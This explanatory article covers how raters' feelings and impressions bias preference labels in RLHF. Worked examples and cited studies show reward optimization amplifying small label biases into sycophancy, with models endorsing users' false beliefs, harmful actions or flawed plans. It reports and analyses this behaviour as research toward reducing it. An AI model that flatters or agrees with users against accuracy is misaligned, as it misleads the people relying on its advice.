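# Keeping raters' emotional reactions out of the reward when AI models are trained on preferences

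## What does it mean to separate a rater's feelings from the reward?

Most AI chatbots are trained partly by having people, called raters, compare the model's answers. A rater reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. This choice is a preference label. The developer then adjusts the model so that it writes more answers like the marked ones. This process is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some raters are paid, and others are ordinary users of a product.

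A developer collects labels to measure a target quality, such as whether an answer is correct or useful. But a rater's choice can also be influenced by an impression, which is an immediate reaction to an answer that flatters, reassures or annoys, and by the mood or tiredness the rater brings to the work. The label shows only which answer the rater chose, not what influenced the choice. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) described the more general problem that training rewards what people approve of, which can differ from what is good, and that a model can exploit the difference. Raters' feelings account for part of that difference, and separating them from the reward means removing that part.

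### Two answers about a business plan

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for advice on her plan for a meal-delivery company, and it writes two answers. In both, it tells her that her marketing budget is too small for the number of customers she expects, that her cash will run out in the seventh month, and that she could test demand on fifty households before signing a lease. In one answer, it makes these points plainly. In the other, it opens by admiring the care and courage behind the plan, words each criticism gently and closes with good wishes.

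Suppose two answers give identical advice, one in a warm tone and the other in a plain one. If raters choose the warm answer more often over many comparisons, with the order of the two shuffled, the preference comes from tone, because nothing else differs. To keep the content the same, the warm answer has to praise the effort without judging the plan's prospects. "What a brilliant plan" would be an assessment of the plan, and a false one if the company goes broke. Real flattery often includes such assessments, which is one reason tone and content are hard to separate in ordinary data.

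Whether a preference for the warm answer is an error depends on the target quality. The two answers give equally good advice, so if the target is the quality of the advice, a systematic preference for either one is a bias. But warmth may count if the target is how much the answer would help this woman, because a person who feels attacked in the first line may never read as far as the cash problem. Tone therefore belongs in the target for some requests, and the developer has to decide whether to include it before anyone can call the preference a mistake.

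### From the label to the model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard procedure. The developer starts with a language model that has already learned from examples of good answers, has it write two answers to each of many prompts, and gives the pairs to raters. The labels then serve to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model connects those numbers to the raters' choices:

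P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training starts with the raters' choices and adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible under the formula. If 60% of raters picked the warm answer about the business plan, a perfect fit would score it about 0.4 higher than the plain one.

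The formula assumes that each answer has one hidden score, and that people's choices depend on that score. It has no separate term for why someone chose an answer, so the next step treats a lead of 0.4 that comes from sounder advice the same as a lead of 0.4 that comes from a compliment.

That step is policy optimization. The policy is the language model in training, and the algorithm adjusts it to maximize the expected reward minus a penalty:

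E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this expression, x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy π writes to it, r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer, and E is the average over prompts and answers. π_ref is the model before this step. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes y in reply to x. It equals zero if nothing has changed. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text that the reward model scores accurately, and it preserves some variety in the answers.

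β stands for optimization pressure. A large β makes departures cheap, so that the policy chases high scores harder. (Notation differs here. Rafailov and colleagues write β for the weight on the penalty, which is the inverse of β as used above.)

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization, which trains a policy without a separate reward model. It expresses the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, then fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the labels by adjusting the policy itself. Because it fits the same formula to the same labels as a separate reward model would, it does not filter out any feelings the labels reflect.

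The formulas give the separation a fairly exact meaning. The reward r is free of a rater's feelings if it gives the same score to any two answers of equal target quality, even when they provoke different feelings. Pleasant answers can still score higher on average, because some feelings track quality, such as a rater's relief at finding a clear and correct answer. A developer who removed everything that goes along with a good feeling would therefore lose some of the signal.

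### Where the emotion comes from

The most direct source of a rater's feelings is the answer itself. The warm reply about the business plan pleases the reader, which makes the reader more likely to choose it. Psychologists call this integral affect, a feeling produced by the thing being judged, and contrast it with incidental affect, which has some other cause. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a paper on how the two combine, uses both terms. The feeling is presumably stronger for the woman who wrote the plan than for a paid rater, because the reply praises her own work.

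Incidental affect corresponds to rater state, which is the mood, fatigue or strain that a rater brings to the task regardless of what the answers contain. A cheerful rater may find both answers a little better than a gloomy rater would, but the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores, so an equal increase in both has no effect on the comparison. Rater state matters when it changes the relative appeal of the two answers, for instance if an exhausted rater wants gentleness more than a rested one does. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that such a shift occurs in raters under strain, but there is no direct evidence for it yet.

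Emotion also enters when a developer treats the reactions users leave in a product as feedback. Nobody has asked these users to judge accuracy, or anything else in particular. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on a million conversations with Meta's assistant, a tenth of which carried a "love" reaction from the user. The researchers read through the reactions by hand and found them mostly on messages with an encouraging tone, messages that ended a conversation happily, and factual answers that seemed correct. But the reward model gave high scores to empathetic, emotionally rich language, often in farewells, and was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. The researchers concluded that it was probably good only for improving tone or style.

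Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are less openly emotional, and a thumbs-up may well mean that the answer solved the problem. OpenAI calls the signal often useful. It added a reward based on these buttons in its April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. It later listed that reward among the changes that may together have pushed the model toward sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or praise the user when accuracy or sound judgment calls for something else. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Single reactions are also more vulnerable to mood than comparisons, where a cheerful user's general goodwill applies to both answers and cancels out.

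### Why more labels do not help

Many errors in preference data, such as misreading a sentence or clicking the wrong button, do little lasting harm. As long as these errors are independent and center on the true preference, their combined effect shrinks as labels accumulate. If raters are evenly divided between a warm answer and its alternative, the share of 1,000 labels that favors the warm answer will typically differ from 50% by about 1.6 percentage points. With 100,000 labels, the difference will typically be about 0.16 points.

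Careless raters who guess are a slightly different case, because their guesses split evenly between the two answers, whichever is better. If one label in five is a random guess, a true preference of 80% is measured as 74%. The reward model then underestimates the gap between the two answers but still scores the better one higher, and the guessing doesn't favor any style.

When emotions push raters toward the same kind of answer, collecting more labels does not remove the bias. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, a fifth of the labels come from raters in a shifted state, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer. The overall preference for that kind of answer rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 points. In the business plan example, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and a reward model that fits the labels perfectly will score the warm answer about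 0.12 higher than the plain one. The fifth and the 15 points are invented, since nobody has measured the real values. The same calculation works with other values, and it does not involve the number of labels, so collecting ten times as many only gives a more precise estimate of 53%.

Impressions may well bias ratings in a shared direction, because they come from the answer and every rater reads the same compliment. This bias can remain even if raters react differently. Some people find gushing irritating and will mark it down, but averaging only cancels the bias if their reactions fully offset those of the people who enjoy it. Moods have more varied causes, so one rater's bad night may offset another's good news. They would also produce a shared bias if many raters worked under the same tiring conditions.

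Shared conditions cause a second problem, separate from the lean itself. When raters' judgments move together, they provide less independent information than the number of raters suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. This makes every estimate less certain but doesn't change the size of the average shift.

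Routine data-quality checks are poor at detecting a bias that raters share. Developers often check whether raters agree with each other, but raters who enjoy the same compliment do agree. Another common test measures how well the reward model predicts labels held out of training. If those labels come from the same raters, a reward model that has learned the bias will pass. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a formal account of what policy optimization then does with a gap like 0.12.

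### Feelings as information, and the halo effect

Someone who sets out to judge advice can end up reporting a feeling instead. *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, a 1983 paper by the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, offers an influential explanation and reports two experiments. In one, 61 students described a happy or sad event from their lives in vivid detail and then rated how satisfied they were with their lives. In the other, an interviewer asked 84 people similar questions on sunny or rainy days. In both experiments, people in a good mood reported more satisfaction.

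The experimenters also gave some participants another explanation for their mood. They told some of the students, who sat in a small soundproofed room, that the room had made earlier participants tense and depressed. They began some of the telephone interviews with a casual question about the weather. People in a bad mood stopped rating their lives lower when they could blame the mood on the room or the weather. The same hints didn't change the ratings of people in a good mood, which makes the finding slightly harder to apply here, since praise produces pleasant feelings.

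Looking back twenty years later, Schwarz and Clore (2003) explained in *Mood as Information* that the pattern arises because people ask themselves, without noticing, "How do I feel about this?" The shortcut is sensible because the feeling often does come from what they are judging. But they can mistake a mood from another source for a reaction to it, unless something makes them doubt that the feeling is relevant.

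Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, tested the weather result on two much larger datasets, one with 90,000 Australian observations and one with a million Americans, and found no effect of the weather on life satisfaction in either. He also pointed out that the original difference, 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, was larger than the gap between newly married and newly widowed people. Schwarz objected that the original experiment was about misattributed mood, which the larger studies did not measure. Simonsohn himself did not think his failure to find the effect refuted the theory.

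Other work gives more reason to expect small effects. In the experiments in *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements*, induced moods changed people's reports about their work, health and personality little or not at all, with possible exceptions for attitudes such as job satisfaction. The direction of the effect can also vary. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* describes an experiment in which a pleasant room made people rate their lives higher but their own housing lower, apparently because the housing seemed worse by comparison. These findings don't show that a rater's mood is harmless, but they give little reason to assume that it has a large effect on how someone compares two answers.

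Impressions need a different explanation. Schwarz and Clore distinguish moods, whose source people tend to lose sight of, from emotions, which are about something and so are harder to attribute to the wrong source. A rater who warms to the praising answer is right about the source of the feeling, because the answer caused it. The rater's mistake, if there is one, is letting a feeling about the tone raise the score for the advice.

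That error has been known for a century as the halo effect, in which an overall liking affects judgments of separate qualities. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, tested it on 118 students at the University of Michigan. Each student watched one of two seven-minute interviews with the same Belgian instructor. In one he was friendly and respectful of his students, and in the other he was cold and distrustful. The students liked the friendly version far better, by 5.48 to 3.18 on an eight-point scale. His friendliness also affected their judgments of qualities it should have had no bearing on. Most students who saw the friendly version found his physical appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Only about half of the first group liked his accent, but the overwhelming majority of the second group found it irritating.

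To check whether he had smiled more when playing the friendly part, the experimenters showed the recordings without sound to 34 other students, who rated his looks and mannerisms almost identically in the two versions. This check could not cover his accent. Nisbett and Wilson also describe an earlier experiment by Landy and Sigall that is closer to rating written answers. Male students gave an essay higher marks if they believed that an attractive woman had written it, and the difference was especially large when the essay was poor.

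The students in Michigan did not notice that liking the instructor had affected their other ratings. When the experimenters asked, most said it had not. Those who had seen the cold version tended to believe the reverse, that his looks and accent had made them like him less. When pressed in conversation, most stood by their denials, and one insisted that she had made up her mind about his appearance before he began to speak. A developer therefore cannot find out whether tone swayed a rater simply by asking.

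## Do impressions change which answer raters prefer?

Raters are bad at reporting what swayed them, so researchers study the answers instead. Some rewrite an answer in a different style and see whether the ratings change. Others look through existing preference labels for features that the winning answers share. They have found that people tend to favor answers that sound confident or agree with the user, sometimes even when those answers are worse. It is much less certain how much of this preference comes from feelings.

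### Confident answers

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write 1,500 answers to everyday requests, such as summarizing a news article or explaining how to do something. Hidden instructions told the models to make some answers sound authoritative and persuasive, make others sound cautious and uncertain, and write others in very simple or very technical language. The remaining answers had no style instruction. One group of crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, scored each answer from 1 to 5. A second group marked errors, including false statements. The researchers also checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

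The two counts of factual errors moved in opposite directions:

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers marked a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

By the researchers' count, the assertive answers were about twice as likely as the hesitant ones to contain a factual error. But the crowdworkers marked such errors three times as often in the hesitant answers. They had been told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so they could presumably have caught many of the errors they missed. The hesitant answers may have been more accurate simply because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

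The researchers' count covers only about 60 answers per style, so 12.5% is a handful of answers, and the people counting knew the hypothesis. These figures all exclude refusals, because the instruction to sound uncertain raised their share from 3.5% to 24%. Technical language did not mislead the crowdworkers in the same way, since they marked factual errors about as often in the technical answers as in the simple ones, and the researchers found somewhat fewer in the technical ones.

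More assertive answers also got higher overall quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that the causation could run either way, since a good answer may seem assertive because it is good. The scoring instructions asked crowdworkers to imagine having sent the request and to consider how happy they would be with each answer, which is close to asking for their impression directly.

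The same paper includes a small demonstration of the halo effect. In an earlier round with 900 answers, the researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that the model had written to a different request. Such an answer is useless to the person asking, but it is no less accurate than any other. The crowdworkers marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in these answers, despite instructions to judge each kind of error separately. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an opinion of an answer at first glance, which then affects how they judge everything else about it. They also found that false statements lowered the overall score much less than refusals did, so a rater's single verdict can easily hide a factual mistake.

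### Answers that agree with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for agreement in labels that Anthropic had already collected. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to what the user already believed. The researchers then fitted a formula much like the Bradley-Terry model, with a weighted sum of features in place of the difference in scores:

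P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if there is no difference. Each α is the weight of that feature when the others are equal. The formula with these 23 weights predicted 71.3% of the choices not used to fit them, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer won, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, enough to turn an even contest into 56 to 44. In a reward model that fits the labels perfectly, that is a reward lead of about 0.24, roughly double the lead in the invented 53 to 47 example. The effect is modest, and it is only a pattern in existing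 data, so raters may have preferred answers that match the user's beliefs for some other reason that none of the 23 features describes.

Sharma and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment with 266 common misconceptions. In each case, a user stated the false belief and asked for a comment. One answer corrected the user and explained why, while the other agreed. The researchers made the agreeing answer unusually convincing by generating 4,096 versions and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false.

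Claude 2's reward model, which had learned helpfulness from human labels, made similar mistakes. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing answer above an explained correction 45% of the time. Across all misconceptions, it scored the agreeing answer above an unexplained correction 95% of the time.

The experiment has less to do with feelings than it might seem. The crowdworkers were judging answers to someone else and did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so agreement with a misconception did not flatter them. When they chose the answer that agreed with a misconception, it was most likely because they could not tell a persuasive falsehood from the truth. To find out how people judge answers that take their own side, researchers need raters with something at stake.

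### When the answer is about the rater

Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied advice on personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026). They first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One dataset consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful actions in another dataset, counting only replies that took a clear position.

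According to the preprint of the same work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the tests ran from March through August 2025 and included GPT-5 and GPT-4o, so the rates apply to models from that period. If raters reward endorsement, we would expect high rates of it, but the high rates could have other causes, so the experiments on people are more useful here.

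In the most realistic experiment, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two versions of the model, one instructed to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. Participants who talked to the endorsing version rated the quality of its answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale, or about 9%. They also rated its competence about 8% higher and its integrity about 9% higher, and said they were more likely to use it again. They left more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologize or make amends.

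Another 1,605 people took part in two experiments with written scenarios. Each imagined having written one of four Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, then read a single reply. Participants rated replies that endorsed the writer higher in quality than replies that did not, by 0.64 points in one experiment and 0.90 in the other.

The first of these experiments, with 804 people, also varied tone separately from the verdict. Some replies read like neutral machine output, and others had the same content in the voice of a close friend. Participants responded to being told they were right, but the friendly tone made no significant difference to their quality ratings. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Cheng and colleagues found only one significant result involving style, an interaction with the verdict in ratings of the model's integrity. For the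 meal-delivery plan, this suggests that "What a brilliant plan" may affect ratings more than gentle wording around the same criticisms. Raters could still have a small preference for warmth, since each participant read only one reply and a rater who sees two side by side might notice a smaller difference.

In the second scenario experiment, everyone read replies written by an AI model, but the researchers told half of the participants that a person had written them. These participants rated the replies 0.64 points higher for quality, although the text was the same.

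Participants often described the endorsing model as objective, fair or honest. According to the preprint, they mentioned objectivity about as often when the model endorsed them as when it condemned them. They apparently did not recognize the endorsement as flattery, much as the students in Michigan did not notice that liking the instructor had affected their other judgments.

### What preference datasets reward

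Cheng's participants rated single answers and were not producing data to train a model. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, examined seven datasets of real preferences. Their method finds features in the data, whereas Sharma and colleagues had to choose which features to look for in advance. It first converts each answer in a pair into an embedding, a long list of numbers representing its meaning, and subtracts one list from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to represent these differences using 32 recurring features, of which about four apply to any given pair. A language model describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when both answers are equally long.

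The researchers removed questions that have objectively correct answers, such as math problems, so the results mostly concern matters of judgment. Several of the rewarded features sound likely to please a reader. In Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries, framing things optimistically and leaving out criticism raised an answer's chance of winning by 12 points. On Reddit, offering anecdotes and encouragement instead of practical guidance raised the chance by 10 points. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14 points.

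But many of these preferences change direction from one dataset to another. Voters on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares answers from two models, strongly favor an informal tone with jokes and exclamations. In PRISM, where raters discussed contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, the same tone had the largest negative effect of all the features compared. Reddit users favor answers that take a critical stance and stress harmful consequences, while raters in Community Alignment disfavor them. The setting, the kinds of raters and what they ask about evidently matter a great deal. A general human liking for warmth or positivity cannot explain these reversals.

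The reason a feature wins or loses is also easy to misread. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasize environmental sustainability fare 34 points worse. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. That seems a likelier explanation than indifference to the environment, since three-quarters of the raters describe themselves as politically center or left. The researchers caution that their features are correlates of the raters' choices and may not be causes. "Encouragement" could likewise stand in for some other quality that Reddit users like.

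### Are the preferred answers simply better?

The main rival explanation is that raters prefer confident and agreeable answers because those answers are often better. Confidence is appropriate when a model is accurate on the subject, as is agreement when the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this explanation for agreement by separating valid user claims from invalid ones.

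The researchers used a language model to judge whether each claim was valid and to place each answer on a seven-step scale, from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 examples, the model's judgments of whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched the human majority 92% of the time. For each dataset, the researchers then subtracted how often raters preferred the less agreeable answer from how often they preferred the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three, the two answers most often agreed with the user equally.

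These averages conceal large differences between kinds of claim:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

If raters rewarded agreement only where it was correct, the numbers in the last row would be zero or negative. The number is negative for Community Alignment, small for HH-RLHF, and the largest in the table for Chatbot Arena. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points for inconsequential claims to 16.3 for consequential ones, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

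One possible reason is that voters on Chatbot Arena judge answers to their own questions, while the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF played the part of a user and were told to choose as if they had written the request. People may find it harder to mark down an answer that excuses something they really did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest more cautiously that the different rating procedures put people in different roles. Two other explanations are hard to rule out. The answers on Chatbot Arena usually come from two different models, and the more agreeable model might also be more capable. The groups of claims may also be fairly small, because the researchers included any group with more than 100 comparisons.

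Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the data weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. Preferred answers in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena were only slightly more likely to agree inappropriately, and in Community Alignment there was almost no difference. They also cite Cheng and others, who found significant but small differences in four preference datasets. But a reward model trained mostly on cases where agreement was right could still learn that agreement is good in general, and then reward it where it is wrong.

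The rival explanation fits less well with the experiments that had an independent standard of quality. Hosking and colleagues found more factual errors in the assertive answers than in the hesitant ones or those with no style instruction, yet crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers. In Cheng's scenario experiments, the higher-rated replies contradicted the Reddit majority's judgment of who was at fault, which is only an opinion but is independent of the person reading the reply.

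Cheng's experiment with real conflicts cannot rule out the rival explanation. The researchers asked for ambiguous disputes, so some participants had probably behaved well, and the endorsing model gave them the more accurate advice. The other model was instructed to disapprove of whatever participants had done, and there was no neutral version, so part of the 0.46-point gap may reflect a fair dislike of undeserved criticism. Answer quality probably accounts for much of the preference for agreement in ordinary data, but it does not explain why people rated the endorsing replies higher in the scenarios or overlooked errors in assertive text.

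### Nobody has measured the feeling in these studies

None of these researchers reports measuring what people felt while judging the answers. They changed or counted features of the text, found that preferences varied with those features, and in some cases suggested that the features influenced preferences by prompting a feeling. They also did not record the mood or tiredness people brought to the task, so we can learn something about impressions from their results, but almost nothing about rater state.

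Confident wording may influence raters without involving emotion at all. Hosking and colleagues expected an effect because people take a confident voice as a sign that the speaker knows the subject. A calm reader could make that inference, and it is often reasonable. It would lead raters to overlook errors in assertive answers even if those answers gave them no pleasure.

Agreement has a similar explanation. Suppose a man believes that he treated his sister fairly. An adviser who agrees will seem to him to have understood the situation, and one who disagrees will seem to have missed something. Given that belief, he has grounds for rating the first adviser as more competent, whether or not the verdict made him feel better. The higher ratings for quality and trust in Cheng's experiments fit this account as well as they fit one based on pleasure. The account fits the scenarios less well, because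 participants had no history with the dispute, although they too may have taken the author's side once they imagined being the author.

Raters' explanations do not settle whether impressions change which answer they prefer. Some raters in Community Alignment wrote down why they preferred an answer, and Movva and colleagues compared these notes with the features their method had found. About 60% of the notes matched at least one of the four features active in the pair of answers, compared with 33% for four features chosen at random. The notes therefore reflect the text to some extent, but a rater who calls an answer "practical" describes the answer but not any reaction to it.

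If raters mistake confidence for knowledge, giving them time and tools to check facts should help. If they enjoy being agreed with, fact-checking may do little in personal advice, where there are few facts to check. Having someone other than the person being flattered rate the answer could matter more.

A more direct test would show raters pairs of answers with the same content but different tones, and ask how each answer made them feel before they choose. If tone works through feelings, the raters who report the strongest reactions should also show the strongest preference. But asking about feelings might change the choice, just as a casual remark about the weather changed the answers of people in a bad mood in Schwarz and Clore's telephone interviews. A second group of raters would therefore have to choose without being asked, so that researchers could measure the question's effect.

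## How does a small bias in the labels become a large change in the model?

If raters choose the warm answer about the business plan 53% of the time, the trained model will usually write the warm answer much more often than that. Policy optimization searches for answers with a high reward rather than matching how often raters chose each one, so a slight preference in the labels can become a strong tendency in the model.

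### From 53% to 77%

With these labels, the warm answer's lead in reward is log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12, where log is the natural logarithm. The objective of policy optimization then has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Each answer y keeps the probability it had before this step, π_ref(y|x), multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it drops out of a comparison between two of them:

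new odds = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

Suppose the model originally wrote the warm and plain answers equally often. At β = 10, the factor is e^1.2, or about 3.3. The warm answer is now 3.3 times as likely as the plain one, which gives it a share of 77%. A bias of 3 points in the labels has become a shift of 27 points in the model. The size of the shift depends heavily on β:

| β | Odds of the warm answer multiplied by | Share of warm answers, starting from 50% |
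|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% |
| 5 | 1.8 | 65% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 20 | 11 | 92% |
| 50 | about 400 | 99.8% |

At β = 1, the model matches the raters exactly, and at higher values it exaggerates their preference. If 60% of raters prefer the sounder of two answers, developers have good reason to want the model to write that one nearly every time, and at β = 10 it does so 98% of the time. The model would exaggerate a 60% preference by the same amount if it came from the answer's tone.

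When one answer is warmer and the other gives better advice, the model favors the warmer one only if the extra reward for warmth is larger than the extra reward for better advice. A small preference for warmth therefore does the most harm when raters can barely tell which answer is better. Suppose the plain answer's advice is good enough that 60% of raters would choose it if both answers had the same tone. The 0.12 reward for warmth cuts its lead from 0.41 to 0.29, and at β = 10 the model still writes the plain answer 95% of the time. But if only 52% of raters would choose it, the same bias cuts the plain answer's share from 69% to 40%.

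The result also depends on how often the model wrote the warm answer before training. A model that wrote it 1% of the time will write it about 3% of the time after training at β = 10. If the developer then trains again with the same biased reward, using the trained model as the new starting point, the odds of the warm answer multiply by 3.3 again, so two rounds at β = 10 have the same effect as one round at β = 20.

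### When does training increase agreement?

A real model can write a vast number of answers to any prompt, and Shapira and colleagues extend the calculation to all of them. They study sycophancy on prompts where the user holds a false belief. Let A equal 1 if an answer endorses that belief and 0 if it doesn't. Their central theorem gives the change in the share of answers that agree with the user:

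change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the answers the model would have written before this step. Training increases agreement exactly when the covariance is positive, which happens when agreeing answers tend to have larger values of e^(βr) than the others. Optimization does this by raising the frequency of agreeing answers the model already writes, not by creating the tendency to agree.

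An equivalent form of the theorem is easier to calculate with:

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of agreeing answers before training, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among them, and m₀ is the average among the rest. The same formula covers the business plan example, with warmth in place of agreement. If the plain answer scores 0, then m₁ is 3.3, m₀ is 1, Z is their average of 2.16, and p(1 − p) is 0.25. The result is 0.27, the same 27 points as before. If the model almost never agrees with a particular false belief before training, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so the bias has little effect on how often the model agrees with that belief.

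The theorem implies that weak optimization increases agreement if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. Shapira and colleagues call this difference in average reward the mean reward gap. They trace it back to the labels through mixed pairs, in which a rater compares an agreeing answer with a correction. For each mixed pair, they take the probability P that a rater prefers the agreeing answer and compute log(P/(1 − P)). They call the average of these values the mixed-pair bias statistic, and it equals the mean reward gap if raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula.

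The mean reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers is an average of log-odds, so it can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose that, for nine out of ten agreeing answers, 60% of raters prefer the answer to a correction, but the tenth is so absurd that only 1% do. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons with corrections. Each of the nine contributes 0.41 to the average, but the tenth contributes −4.6, so the mean gap is about −0.09. Under very weak optimization, a reward learned from these labels would make the model slightly less agreeable.

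That protection disappears under stronger optimization, because the model stops writing the absurd answers and only the appealing ones remain to compete with the corrections. If half of the model's answers agreed at the start, the theorem gives 57% agreement at β = 1 and 98% at β = 10. Conversely, if most corrections score poorly but a few score very high, weak optimization may increase agreement while strong optimization reduces it, because the model comes to write mostly those few corrections. A developer who knows only the average rewards therefore cannot always predict the effect of strong optimization.

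The bias favors whatever the user believes, so a dataset with equal numbers of users on both sides of a political question could still teach a reward model to favor agreement. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. They also derive a penalty on agreement that would cancel its increase.

The theory assumes unlimited labels, a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern in them, and optimization that reaches the exact solution. Real reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons and extrapolate to the rest, and real training only approximates the solution, so an actual model could end up above or below the 77% in the example. Raters' choices also may not fit the Bradley-Terry formula. In that case, the sign of the bias statistic still predicts the sign of the mean reward gap if the bias is large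 compared with the error in the fit, but otherwise the prediction can fail. In a four-answer case constructed by Shapira and colleagues, the statistic is 0.32 in favor of agreement, but the fitted reward is on average 0.07 lower for agreeing answers.

### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often three public reward models favor agreement with a falsehood. The models had roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters and were all trained on human preferences. In each prompt, the user either added a wrong guess to a factual question ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or challenged the model's first answer to one ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). One user, for example, asked whether muscle can turn into fat and guessed that it can. For each prompt, a language model was instructed to write 64 answers that supported the user's view and 64 that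 were accurate and corrected mistakes.

Answers that agreed with the user's mistake had a higher average reward than corrections on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The rates were similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Corrections had the higher average reward on most prompts, so these reward models had not learned to reward agreement in every case. But optimization would push a model toward repeating the user's mistake on the rest.

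The researchers then checked whether the reward gap predicts what optimization does. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This method applies optimization pressure without any training, and a larger N applies more. The effect can be strong even when the reward gap is small, because only the ranking of the answers counts. If a model can write only the warm and plain answers from the business plan example, with equal probability, four attempts will include at least one warm answer 94% of the time, and the warm answer will then be selected no matter how small its lead in score.

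As predicted, the selected answers became more sycophantic as N grew on prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average reward, and less sycophantic on the other prompts. The researchers had measured the reward gaps on answers from different models, so the two measurements didn't have to agree. They also found that a model was more sycophantic after ordinary reinforcement learning than before it.

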